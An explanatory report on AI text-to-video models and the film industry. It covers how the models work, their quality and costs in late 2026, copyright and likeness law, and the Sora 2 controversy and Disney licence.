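# AI-generated video and Hollywood: quality, production, jobs and legal risk

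## How AI video is made and which rights it touches

A text-to-video model is an AI system that generates a video clip from a written description, and often also from images, footage or recordings that the user supplies. The technology drew wide attention when OpenAI introduced Sora in February 2024. By the end of that year, Kuaishou, Runway, Google and several others had their own systems, according to *Wan* (2025), the Alibaba Wan Team's technical report on its own model. Early systems mostly made silent video, but many current ones generate speech, sound effects and music together with the picture, which developers call native audio. Clips still last only seconds. *OmniVChat* (2026), a paper on audio-visual dialogue, gives a maximum of 15 seconds for Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 and 30 for Alibaba's Wan 3.0.

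Film and television companies own films and characters that AI video models may reproduce, and they also want to use the models for effects shots, backgrounds and sometimes whole productions. If a generated shot copies something or someone, the cost can fall on the company that trained the model, the service that offered it, the person who wrote the prompt or the producer who used the footage. It can also remain with the performer or studio whose work was copied. Contracts and insurance partly settle who pays, and the rest depends on who copied what and when.

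### From a description to a clip

Ten seconds of 720p video (1280 by 720 pixels) at 24 frames a second contain 240 frames and about 221 million pixels, each with three colour values. That is too much to generate directly, so a separate network, the autoencoder, compresses video into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent representation, and can expand such a grid back into watchable frames. The autoencoder in *Wan* compresses video by a factor of 4 in time and 8 along each side of the picture, but stores 16 values at each position instead of three, which leaves about one number for every 48 in the original. The main network then groups the grid into blocks of two by two positions, called tokens. Each token represents a patch of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames, and all later computation works on these tokens. *Moving Alphabet* (2026), a controlled study of training data for video models,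 uses the same proportions and calls them the standard recipe.

Generation begins from noise, a grid of random numbers with the same shape as a compressed clip. Wan and many other recent models acquire the ability to turn noise into video through a training method called flow matching. The developer takes a real compressed clip x1, draws random noise x0, picks a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

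x_t = (1 − t)x0 + t·x1

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clip. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and a caption, and is trained to predict x1 − x0, the direction from the noise to the clip. Training adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, to reduce the squared error of that prediction. If a number in the grid is −0.4 in the noise and 0.8 in the clip, the mixture at t = 0.25 is −0.1 and the correct prediction is 1.2. Moving from −0.1 at a rate of 1.2 for the remaining 0.75 of t gives the clip value, 0.8.

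When a user requests a new clip, there is no finished clip x1 to work from. The software starts from fresh noise, uses the network to predict a direction, takes a small step that way, and repeats. *FlowAWR* (2026) derives that the best prediction at any stage points towards an average of all the clips that could have produced the current mixture. Early on, that average is blurry, so the first steps settle little beyond layout and broad motion, and later steps add detail. One version of Wan runs its network 100 times per clip by default. In *SQuad*, Karnewar, Korzhenkov and colleagues (2026) trained a faster copy that needs six runs.

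The network that makes these predictions is a transformer. Its central operation, attention, compares every token with every other, gives each pair a weight, and updates each token with a weighted mix of the rest. How a sleeve looks in the last second can therefore depend on how it looked in the first, and a face can stay the same while the camera moves around it.

A text encoder also turns the prompt into a sequence of tokens, 512 long in Wan, and a further attention step relates each patch of video to the prompt's words. This works because developers train the model on clips paired with descriptions, most of which other AI models now write. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) reports that Kandinsky Lab, which makes open models, captioned 20 million video scenes by machine, in Russian and English and at four levels of detail.

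Many models also accept a reference image, clip or recording, which makes a person, object or voice look or sound the same in the result. Kandinsky compresses the user's image like any other frame, places it in the sequence beside the noisy frames, and marks it as given. When the developers assigned the image to a later moment in the clip, the model used it at that moment. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 takes up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, according to its technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026). This mechanism treats a photograph the user took and a still from somebody else's film the same way.

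For native audio, Kandinsky adds a second stream of tokens for sound, which exchanges information with the video stream in every block of the network. *DreamX-Creator 1.0* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) connects the two streams only in the second half of the network. Both models remove noise from voice and picture together, which is how the lips come to match the words.

### Why clips are short

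The ten seconds of 720p video from above make a convenient example. Compression in time leaves 240 / 4 = 60 slices. Each slice is 720 / 16 = 45 tokens high and 1280 / 16 = 80 tokens wide. The clip therefore has 60 × 45 × 80 = 216,000 tokens. (Wan's autoencoder treats the first frame separately, which adds one slice and changes little.)

Full attention compares each token with every token, about 47 billion pairs, in every layer of the network at every step from noise to clip. Twenty seconds would have 432,000 tokens and about 187 billion pairs. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation needed for the comparisons. The rest of the network's computation only doubles, so the total grows less than fourfold, and the comparisons take up a larger share of it. *Wan* reports that they take up to 95 percent of training time for sequences of a million tokens, which is about 46 seconds of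 video at the rate in this example.

Generating even short clips is slow. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse Attention for Visual Generation* that the older Wan2.1 model takes about 56 minutes to make five seconds of 720p video on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Computing cost therefore limits what a model can practically make, but that limit is rising because services spread the work over many newer chips and researchers have found ways to skip most of the comparisons between tokens. Karnewar and colleagues compare tokens first within small windows and then across windows, which halved the transformer's running time with no loss on a standard quality benchmark.

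Longer scenes are usually made by generating one clip after another, each conditioned on the last, and errors accumulate until the scene drifts. To keep an actor's face and costume consistent over forty shots, a production has to rely on reference inputs, and it needs the rights to use them.

### Where a legal claim can arise

United States copyright law gives the owner of a film the exclusive right to copy it, adapt it, distribute it, and perform or display it publicly. Direct infringement means doing one of these things oneself without permission or a valid defence. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), the owner has to prove a valid copyright and copying of original elements of the work. The owner does not have to prove knowledge, so somebody who copies in good faith still infringes. Owners can claim statutory damages without proving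 any loss. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives the range as $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Damages for a thousand films could therefore range from $750,000 to $30 million, or up to $150 million if all the infringement was wilful.

Claims can arise at four points, starting before the model exists, when developers assemble a training set. They download works, convert and filter them, and copy them again to fast storage. The U.S. Copyright Office considers it clear that these steps involve the owner's right of reproduction, and deleting the files afterwards does not change that. The data pool for *Wan* came from "internal copyrighted sources" and from publicly accessible data, which may or may not have been licensed. The team also cropped out watermarks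 and logos.

Whether the finished model itself contains copies is more contested. The advocacy group Public Knowledge told the Copyright Office that the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion take up 4 gigabytes, while the images in the smallest version of its training set take up about 80,000 gigabytes. No compression could fit all of those images into the weights, but a model could still store some of them. Researchers who gave an image model the name "Ann Graham Lotz" got back a near-duplicate of a portrait from the training data. The Office considers weights a copy only of works whose protected expression they substantially retain. If weights do count as a copy, each person who copies the file might also infringe, which matters a great deal for open-weights models because anyone can download and run them. In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues listed LTX-2.3 and MOVA among the video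 models with downloadable weights; the makers of Seedance 2.5 and Kling 3.0 had released none.

The developer's main answer to a claim over training is fair use, the US defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose or adds a new character;
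2. the nature of the copied work, with creative works such as films better protected than factual ones;
3. how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was;
4. the effect on the market for the original or on its value.

None of the four fair use factors decides a case alone. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) quotes the Office's view that training on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative". That is encouraging for developers, but it covers only part of the first factor. Under the fourth, the Office considers lost sales, lost licence fees and the dilution of a market by competing output, and a video model that makes film-like footage is legally vulnerable on all three. Courts have begun to rule on particular models, but the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, updated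 17 November 2026, still listed infringement through training among the questions that generative AI has raised.

A second claim can arise when a generated clip contains a protected character. Users have obtained near-exact film stills and recognisable characters from generative models, and the U.S. Copyright Office considers such outputs likely to infringe. An output need only be substantially similar to the protected work, not identical. A ruling that the developer's training was lawful would not excuse the clip, because the clip is a new copy with its own effect on the market.

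It is unclear who made that copy, because the user chose the words, the service ran the computation, and the developer trained the model to be able to produce the character. If a court decides that the service did the copying, the service is a direct infringer. If the user did, the owner can hold the service liable only through secondary liability, which is responsibility for someone else's infringement. US courts recognise two forms. Vicarious liability falls on a party that profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, as when the owner of a music venue lets bands perform songs without a licence. Contributory liability requires intent, and since the Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony* an owner can show intent only by proving that the defendant induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. The Congressional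 Research Service expects the decision to make suits over users' output harder to win against AI companies, among others. Studios therefore have a strong reason to argue that the service itself does the copying. An output filter, which blocks prompts or results showing protected characters or real people, prevents infringing clips, but an owner can also use it as evidence that the service could have stopped the ones that got through.

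The third kind of claim concerns a real person's face or voice. Copyright in a photograph or film usually belongs to the photographer or studio, and it does not protect the face or voice of the person recorded. Performers rely mainly on the right of publicity, which is a person's right to control commercial use of their name, face or voice. In the United States this right comes mostly from state law, so its reach varies by state, and the usual defences are based on free speech rather than copyright's fair use. If a user uploads a film still to make a digital replica, a computer-made version of an identifiable performer, the studio may have a claim over the still and the actor a claim over the face. A licence from the studio does not by itself settle the actor's claim.

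The fourth possible infringement occurs when the finished work is released. Selling copies, screening a film in cinemas and streaming it each use one or more of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. A streaming service that shows a series with one infringing shot can be a direct infringer even if nobody on its staff used the AI model. Release also tends to make infringement more serious, because a film distributed worldwide may harm more people's markets than a clip on an artist's hard drive.

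### Who could be sued over a film

Suppose an artist at a visual-effects company uploads a reference picture to an online video model to make one shot of a feature film, and the result looks much like a character from another studio's film. That studio could sue the model's developer over training and perhaps over the output. It could also sue the service that ran the model, which may be a separate company that resells access to several developers' systems. The studio could sue the artist and the effects company for writing the prompt and delivering the shot, and the production company for putting it in the film. It could also sue the distributor, the broadcaster or streaming service, and the cinemas for showing it. If the shot also resembles a living actor, the actor can bring a separate claim against those who used the likeness commercially.

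The choice of model changes this list. If the effects company runs an open-weights model on its own machines, there is no outside service between the developer and the artist, and no outside filter on the output. The effects company then takes on whatever legal exposure the service would have had.

The company that is sued may also not be the one that pays in the end. Producers commonly promise distributors that a film infringes nobody's rights, and agree by contract to cover the distributor's legal costs and damages if it does (an indemnity). A studio may well sue the streaming service because it has more money, and the service will then claim those costs from the producer.

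## What the leading video models could do in late 2026

In November 2026, productions could choose from at least six strong text-to-video models: Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, Kuaishou's Kling 4.0, Alibaba's Wan 3.0, H3 from the Shanghai company MiniMax, and Vidu Q4 Preview from the Beijing company Shengshu. OpenAI had no current video model because it had announced in March that it would discontinue Sora.

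### Length, resolution and price

By November, native audio was expected and standard clips ran for 15 to 30 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). Seedance 2.5 and Kling 4.0 can generate 30 seconds of video in a single generation. Seedance 2.0 accepted 15 reference inputs. Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 50 and lets users extend a clip to 90 seconds, according to 爱范儿's *马斯克要用AI打造《奥德赛》电影，我用小云雀Seedance 2.5提前实现了* (2026), a largely promotional review on a Chinese technology site.

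Google's model makes shorter clips. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced 15-second generation and editing on 5 November, along with a 30 percent price cut. Users can then request changes in conversation, and each request can add 3 to 10 seconds, up to a total of 30, according to TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), a software directory page that cites Google's documentation. Vidu Q4 Preview stops at 16 seconds, according to *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a November comparative test by the Chinese technology publication Guangzhui Intelligence on DoNews.

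Several makers now charge similar prices. Google charges about 10 cents for a second of 1080p video. Shengshu charges 0.75 yuan, or about 11 cents at seven yuan to the dollar, for a second at the same resolution, according to *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*, an October article on the Chinese business site 钛媒体. MiniMax charged 0.8 yuan a second in China for H3 at the higher 2K resolution, according to *实测MiniMax H3 VS Seedance2.5* (2026), a test that the news site Huxiu (虎嗅) republished from the WeChat account Guixingren Pro. ByteDance raised its price for a million tokens of 720p video from 46 yuan with Seedance 2.0 to 70 yuan with Seedance 2.5.

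| Model | Longest single generation | Resolution and reference inputs | Price and access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 15 s | Up to 4K; six images | $0.07 a second at 720p, $0.104 at 1080p, $0.209 at 4K; paid developer interface | TrustList |
| Seedance 2.5 | 30 s | 720p in ByteDance's Xiaoyunque app; 50 images, clips and recordings | 70 yuan per million tokens at 720p | 爱范儿, 钛媒体, 虎嗅 |
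| Kling 4.0 | 30 s | Up to 4K; reference images | Open to all users since 15 October; Kuaishou's earlier prices ran from 0.9 yuan a second at 720p to 3 yuan at 4K | DoNews, 钛媒体 |
| MiniMax H3 | 15 s in Guixingren Pro's tests | 2K; images, video and audio | 0.8 yuan a second at 2K; downloadable weights | 虎嗅 |
| Wan 3.0 | 30 s | Reference images | Alibaba's own services | *OmniVChat*, DoNews |
| Vidu Q4 Preview | 16 s | Up to 4K; 15 images and three recordings | 0.6 yuan a second at 720p, 0.75 at 1080p; launch offers from 0.09 | DoNews, 钛媒体 |

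### What an Elo score measures

Most comparisons of picture quality rely on two public leaderboards, one run by Arena and the other by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On both, a voter sees two clips made from the same prompt, does not know which models produced them, and picks the better one. The platform converts the votes into Elo scores, a type of rating that comes from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the share of votes that A should win is

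P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* gave Seedance 2.0 a score of 1,211 and Google's Veo 3.1 a score of 1,094. The predicted share of votes for Seedance is 1/(1 + 10^(−117/400)), or about 66 percent. The 117-point lead is large for a leaderboard, but voters would still prefer Veo's clip about one time in three.

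Only the gap between two scores on the same leaderboard is meaningful. Arena gave Seedance 2.0 a score of 1,460 in the spring, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Arena and Artificial Analysis use different scales, so this score doesn't mean the model did better on Arena.

By late August, three models were effectively tied at the top of Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, where each model animates a supplied picture. Seedance 2.0 had 1,191 points, H3 had 1,184 and Gemini Omni Flash, an earlier version of Google's current model, had 1,182. The margins of error were seven to nine points either way, and a model with a seven-point lead would be expected to win only 51 percent of votes. Open-weights models had also improved quickly. LTX-2.3 Fast, which led them on the June text-to-video board, had 955 points in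 the August table, and H3, another open-weights model, would be expected to win 79 percent of votes against it.

Price was a poor guide to quality in the same table. Veo 3.1 cost $24 a minute and scored 1,084, while Gemini Omni Flash cost $6 a minute and would win about 64 percent of votes against it.

Rankings change within weeks. Wan 3.0 entered Arena's video ranking in the top three in early September. In the week of 9 to 15 November it was eighth, behind Seedance 2.0 (sixth) and Seedance 2.5 (seventh), according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. DoNews reported that Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash had topped two Arena boards on its release a few days earlier.

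Seedance 2.5 ranks just below the cheaper model it replaced. The gap may be within the margin of error, but it's probably also because people vote on one short clip, and much of what ByteDance added, such as longer takes and dozens of reference inputs, makes no difference to that vote. Voters can't tell whether the hero has the same face in the next shot, how many failed attempts came before, or whether an editor could change the background without losing the performance. They also have no reason to mark a clip down for copying somebody's character.

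H3 led the October ranking for animating pictures on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, with 71.46 points, while Wan 3.0 scored 66.63 and Seedance 2.5 scored 64.63 (快科技, *中国AI视频模型比拼*, 2026). However, SuperCLUE gives zero for any task that a service blocks or cannot complete, and Seedance 2.5 lost points because of restrictions on real people, length limits and content checks. Its score therefore reflects ByteDance's rules as well as the model's ability. This scoring is fair from a producer's point of view, since a producer can't use a shot the service won't generate, but it doesn't measure how good the picture would have been.

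### Acting, continuity and following instructions

Guixingren Pro's August comparison of H3 and Seedance 2.5 shows that a better-looking clip can be less useful. The testers asked for a continuous 15-second shot of a fox meeting a dinosaur skeleton in a museum at night, and specified five camera movements. H3 kept the fox, the hall and the reflections consistent, and the result looked like the end of a fantasy film. But it left out the opening dive through a whale skeleton, and the fox never properly ran. Seedance carried out most of the camera directions but added cuts. Stone columns disappeared between shots, and several skeletons turned into living animals.

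The models split the same way on a soft-drink advertisement. H3's version had more polished lighting, while Seedance's ended on the correct can. 虎嗅 cautions that the testers ran the two models through different products at different resolutions, so differences in sharpness may not come from the models.

Guangzhui's test in November covered Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0. One writer judged the clips by eye and described one result per model for each task, so a second attempt might have changed some of the rankings. The errors still matter, because each would force an editor to cut around the shot or generate it again.

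The first task was to generate a fight in an office, with a volley of punches, a slow-motion slap that sends a pair of glasses flying, and a last blow that throws the victim over a desk. Seedance did best, and the writer thought how the cheek deformed under the slap matched the standard of a big-budget film. Vidu followed most of the prompt, but its punches lacked force and the glasses had an extra arm. In Kling's clip, the clear lenses broke into black fragments, and Wan replaced the slap with a punch.

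The prompt for the acting test described a man who weeps, finds that he has won the lottery, notices that the ticket has expired and ends on a bitter smile, all within 15 seconds. Seedance again produced the most convincing face, with a trembling mouth at the start and a believable smile at the end. Kling distorted the man's features too much when he showed joy. In Vidu's clip, the man began shaking too early, but his eyes were good in the final seconds. Wan managed the opening, but the man's last expression looked more like resignation than despair.

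Wan was best at keeping objects consistent. The test supplied pictures of three characters and several props, including a set of scales, a horseshoe magnet and a watermelon, and called for a video of a quarrel at a fruit stall. Only Wan reproduced the stall's striped umbrella exactly, and it got the scales and magnet right, though the melon's flesh changed from white to red. Vidu got everything but the umbrella right. Kling changed the colour of the scales and the number on their display. Seedance made the magnet round and lost a bystander's scooter.

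A production that needs the same prop in forty shots might therefore use one model for those shots and another for a close-up of an actor. Mixing models adds legal work and risk, because each service has its own terms and filters and may come from a different developer, whose training data could lead to a claim.

The last of these tasks was a dance with nine consecutive moves. Seedance and Wan generated essentially all of them, Vidu fitted all nine into its 16 seconds but garbled the lettering on a sign, and Kling left one out. In January, none of the leading platforms had produced the dances requested in The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026). Newer models partly explain the difference, but the tasks also differed, because The Markup asked for particular dances while Guangzhui's prompt spelled out each movement.

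Guangzhui's prompts would also have worried a film's lawyers, because the fight was between two characters from a Chinese television drama and the dancers were the chip executives Jensen Huang and Lisa Su.

### Physical realism

Eating spaghetti has been a standard test for video models since early AI clips of the actor Will Smith doing so became notorious for their writhing noodles. Guangzhui asked the four models for a clip of a woman twisting spaghetti round a fork, eating it and drinking orange juice. None showed the noodles winding properly. Seedance and Wan moved the fork around in pasta that was already bundled. Kling skipped the twisting, but its movements looked natural. In Vidu's clip, the noodles lay loose on the plate and were suddenly coiled when the fork came up.

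When the ball at one end of a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging steel balls, strikes the row, the ball at the other end should swing out while the middle three stay almost still. Kling's video came closest, at nearly the correct speed. Seedance's showed the right motion but ran too slowly. In Vidu's, two balls merged, and after about five seconds the balls began to fly around. Wan's was wrong from the start.

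In the moving-light test, a man in a dark room passes a lighter across his face, holds it under his chin and blows it out. The shadows have to follow the flame. Seedance handled this best. Kling did well until the lighter reached his chin, when the light on his face changed about a second late. An audience might not identify the mistake, but a visual-effects supervisor would probably reject the shot.

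These failures are consistent with how the models work, since nothing in the method described earlier counts noodles or calculates a ball's momentum. The same weakness appeared in Guixingren Pro's hardest task, which was to show one robot handling one cube from four camera angles at once. H3 produced four nearly identical views. Seedance's views differed, but the robot's movements had little to do with the instructions.

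*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed, Culp et al., 2025) measured the problem more systematically on earlier models. It used 396 videos of 66 physical scenarios, such as collisions and spilling liquids, each filmed twice from three angles. Models received the beginning of a scene and had to generate the next five seconds. The paper scored how closely the location, timing and amount of movement matched the real footage, with 100 meaning as close a match as two real recordings of the same event. No model reached 30. The original Sora scored poorly, even though its clips were the hardest for an AI judge to distinguish from real ones. Much better models have since replaced those in the study, so the scores are out of date, but the finding that a clip can look real and still get the physics wrong matches Guangzhui's results.

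*Video Reality Test* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human experts and AI models could tell real clips from generated ones, using close-up videos with prominent sounds, such as cutting and tapping. The human experts were right about 81 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The best AI judge was right only 56 percent of the time on clips from Veo 3.1 Fast. The 81 percent figure probably overstates how often ordinary viewers would notice generated video, because experts who know that some clips are fake look much harder than a cinema audience does. Veo 3.1 Fast is also well behind the current leaders.

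When ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, it listed weaknesses including unstable details, distorted audio, inaccurate lettering and trouble keeping several subjects consistent, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. The garbled sign in Vidu's dance scene and the missing scooter in Seedance's market scene suggest that the problems with lettering and consistency have lessened but remain.

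### What it costs to generate a 90-minute film

In August, Artificial Analysis listed H3 at $7.80 for a minute of 1080p video. At that price, ninety minutes would cost $702 if every clip were usable on the first attempt. That never happens, so the total depends mostly on how much footage a production throws away.

Until recently, producers discarded most of the footage they generated. Chinese producers called repeated generation "drawing cards", and some companies employed people to split scripts into 15-second shots, generate each one repeatedly, and pick out the good results. The brokerage BOC International, quoted by 钛媒体, put the average success rate for a single attempt at about 20 percent before Seedance 2.0 and at up to 90 percent with it. At those rates, the footage needed for each minute kept fell from five minutes to as little as about 1.1 minutes.

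The 90 percent figure is a maximum, and a clip that succeeds on its own may still not match the shots before and after it. Directors may also reject technically perfect takes, as they do with live actors. Five minutes generated for each minute kept is therefore a low estimate for a feature, and a demanding production might need 20 or even 100.

In November, Google charged $0.104 a second for 1080p video from Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, or $6.24 a minute. It charged $0.209 a second for 4K, or $12.54 a minute. Google produces both resolutions by upscaling lower-resolution video.

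| Minutes generated per minute kept | H3, 1080p, August | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 1080p, November | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 4K, November |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | $3,510 | $2,808 | $5,643 |
| 20 | $14,040 | $11,232 | $22,572 |
| 100 | $70,200 | $56,160 | $112,860 |

Even the largest of these sums is small for a feature film, but it buys only raw clips. If 100 minutes are generated for each minute kept, a 90-minute film requires 9,000 minutes of footage, which takes 150 hours to watch once. The production also has to pay writers, a director, editors, sound mixers, artists who repair faulty shots, and any performers whose faces or voices it uses. It has to pay for licences for reference material, legal checks and insurance too. A clip that no insurer will cover may be worth nothing to a distributor, even if it was cheap to generate.

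These prices may not last. Kuaishou's Kling business lost more than 2 billion yuan between the start of 2025 and March 2026, according to DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026), and does not expect a profitable quarter until the end of 2028. ByteDance's Jimeng raised the price of a 15-second clip from 45 credits to 120 the day after Sora's closure. A studio could avoid such increases by running H3 on its own graphics processors, but it would have to pay for the hardware and take on the legal risk of using an open-weights model.

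### Making video by writing code

General-purpose AI models can make video another way, by writing code. For instance, a user can describe a promotional film to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the model writes a program that sets the appearance and position of each piece of text, shape or picture at every moment. Ordinary software then turns those instructions into frames. Claude can also find pictures, add a voice-over and assemble the parts. DoNews reports that one user made a promotional video for a start-up this way for about $2.

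The main advantage of making video with code is control. If a client wants a blue logo instead of a red one, the model or a programmer changes a line of code and leaves everything else as it was. A text-to-video model usually has to regenerate some or all of the clip, which might change something else. Code also renders lettering and charts accurately, so it suits explanatory videos, animated graphics and advertisements that need many small revisions. By early November, a public collection on the code-sharing site GitHub contained more than 400 videos made with Opus 5.5.

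Code written this way does not produce people as realistic as those from Seedance or Kling. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes closer to conventional film-making because it can operate 3D programs such as Blender and Unreal Engine. A 3D scene stores the shape and position of every object, so a horseshoe magnet keeps its shape when the camera moves, and the software can calculate how light from a lighter's flame falls on a face. An artist can open the same file and move the camera by hand. The realism depends on the quality of the 3D models, surfaces and animation, which are expensive to make well.

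The creator Nate Herk gave Astra a single open-ended instruction to make a YouTube video about its own release. Astra researched the subject, wrote a script, generated narration in a cloned voice, added an AI presenter and edited the result with music and effects. Anyone making such a video still needs permission to use pictures, music or a voice that belong to somebody else.

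## Sora 2 and the Disney licence

OpenAI released its Sora 2 model on 30 September 2025 together with a social app, also called Sora, where people could make and watch short AI videos. Famous characters soon appeared in many of the videos. Three days after the launch, OpenAI promised copyright owners more control. In December, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion in the company. In March 2026, before Disney had invested anything, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora.

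OpenAI's launch post, *Sora 2 is here*, presented a model that generated speech and sound effects along with video and could follow instructions across several shots. OpenAI offered it free at first, by invitation, in the United States and Canada. Its only plan for earning money from the model was to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded its computing capacity. Just before the launch, Babu reported for Reuters that clips could last up to ten seconds, citing documents seen by Wired.

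### Separate rules for characters and faces

Sora 2 launched with an opt-out rule for copyrighted characters, which allowed their use until the owner objected. It had an opt-in rule for real people's faces and voices, so the person had to agree first.

OpenAI began telling studios and talent agencies about the opt-out only about a week before the launch, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Babu summarised. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* reported that OpenAI refused blanket requests, so a studio could not exclude all its works in one request. Owners could also use an online form to ask for the removal of particular videos. Disney opted out early, but a small animation company that had never heard of the rule was included by default.

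The opt-out gave OpenAI little legal protection, because an owner who doesn't opt out has not given permission. OpenAI would still have had to rely on fair use or argue that its users did the copying. Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, said the company was "certainly opening themselves up to lawsuits in particular cases", according to The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app* (2025).

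The rule for faces was much stricter. Users who wanted to appear in videos had to make a short recording in the app, which was used to verify their identity and capture their face and voice. They could then decide who else could use their likeness, see every video containing it, including other people's drafts, and withdraw permission at any time. OpenAI probably treated faces differently partly because an app can collect this consent in a minute, while a licence for a studio's characters takes months to negotiate.

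### The objections

*OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (Barkin, 2025) describes a clip that put Ronald McDonald into an episode of the dating show *Love Is Blind*. Another showed SpongeBob SquarePants preparing illegal drugs, according to MPR News (2025). The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, complained that infringing videos had "proliferated on OpenAI's service and across social media". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, said owners could not feasibly find every use of their material.

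Any opt-out rule has a serious problem because it puts the burden of policing on the rights holder. OpenAI could check each prompt and clip on its own computers, while a studio had to search a fast-growing feed and then the other social networks where users had already copied clips. Cartoon Brew reported that talent agencies and studios were advising clients to opt out.

On Friday 3 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two changes in *Sora update #1*, a post on his personal blog. First, owners would get "more granular control" over their characters, which Altman compared to the opt-in rule for faces. They could set conditions for the use of their characters or forbid it completely. Second, OpenAI would try sharing revenue with owners who allowed their characters to be used. The post moved towards opt-in but did not explicitly state that every character would be blocked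 until its owner agreed. Altman also warned that some clips would get past the new controls.

The prospect of sharing revenue did not quickly persuade copyright owners. In mid-October, copyright lawyer Glenn Pudelka said early signs suggested owners "are not opting in", as quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Sora 2 Copyright Calculations Highlight New Role for Agencies as Risk Whisperers* (2025).

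The stricter rule for faces also failed. Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, told SAG-AFTRA that Sora users were generating videos of him. On 20 October, SAG-AFTRA (2025) issued a joint statement with Cranston, OpenAI, two large talent agencies and the agents' trade association. The statement acknowledged that Sora had produced Cranston's voice and likeness without consent or payment, although OpenAI's policy had required consent from the start. OpenAI expressed regret for what the statement called "unintentional generations" and agreed to work with the union and agencies on stronger safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*.

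OpenAI's rules allowed the SpongeBob clip but not the Cranston clips. To stop clips like Cranston's, OpenAI needed a better output filter, because the model could evidently produce his face without a recording made in the app. According to the documents Wired saw, users also could not upload photographs or videos from their phones, so the model had presumably learned what Cranston looks and sounds like from its training data. Such a model can imitate any actor who appears often enough in that data unless the filter blocks the output.

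Dead people could not record themselves or give consent. According to AP (2026), users made videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers doing outlandish things, and OpenAI restricted such videos only after family estates and the actors' union protested.

Japanese publishers and animation studios objected to Sora's training as well as its clips. Their anti-piracy body, the Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), has 36 corporate members, including Studio Ghibli, the manga publisher Shueisha and the games company Square Enix, according to GMA Network. On 27 October, CODA (2025) asked OpenAI to stop training on members' works without permission and to respond sincerely to their complaints about Sora's output. It argued that Japanese law generally requires permission before a work is used, so a service cannot avoid liability by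 letting owners object afterwards.

CODA sent its request more than three weeks after Altman's post. The new controls limited what Sora would show, so they could not have met CODA's first demand, which concerned what OpenAI had copied to build the model. CODA inferred that copying from how closely Sora's clips resembled Japanese works. The inference is reasonable, but resemblance alone does not establish where OpenAI got the material, since trailers, fan videos and merchandise also show the characters. CODA said only that copying during training "may" infringe when the model reproduces particular works.

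### What Disney agreed to

Disney and OpenAI announced their agreement on 11 December 2025. It would let users of Sora and of ChatGPT's image generator make short videos and pictures for three years with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, along with their costumes, props, vehicles and settings. Disney+ would stream a selection of the videos. Disney also planned to use OpenAI's models in its own products and to give employees ChatGPT. The companies expected the first licensed clips in early 2026.

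The licence excluded actors' faces and voices. It covered "animated, masked and creature characters", so users could have put Darth Vader or a stormtrooper in a clip, but Han Solo only in animated or illustrated form. As described earlier, these rights are separate; Disney can license the character of Han Solo, but its copyright does not include Harrison Ford's face. Actors also voice the animated characters, and the licence excluded those voices too, according to *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*, an article in The Batch that cites the New York Times. The licence also ruled out sex, drugs, alcohol and meetings with other companies' characters.

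A user who stayed within these limits would have had Disney's permission to use the characters in the clip. The announcement did not mention training or who would pay if a licensed clip also copied material owned by someone else.

Disney was to pay $1 billion in cash for a stake of about 0.2 percent in OpenAI, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Ghaffary and Buckley reported for Bloomberg on 16 December, in *OpenAI deal to license Disney characters is entirely in stock*, that OpenAI would pay for the characters entirely in stock warrants.

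A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. If the fixed price is $100 and the share rises to $146, the holder can buy at $100 and gain $46. If the share stays below $100, the warrant is worth nothing when it expires. The two companies did not give the number or price of Disney's warrants in their announcement.

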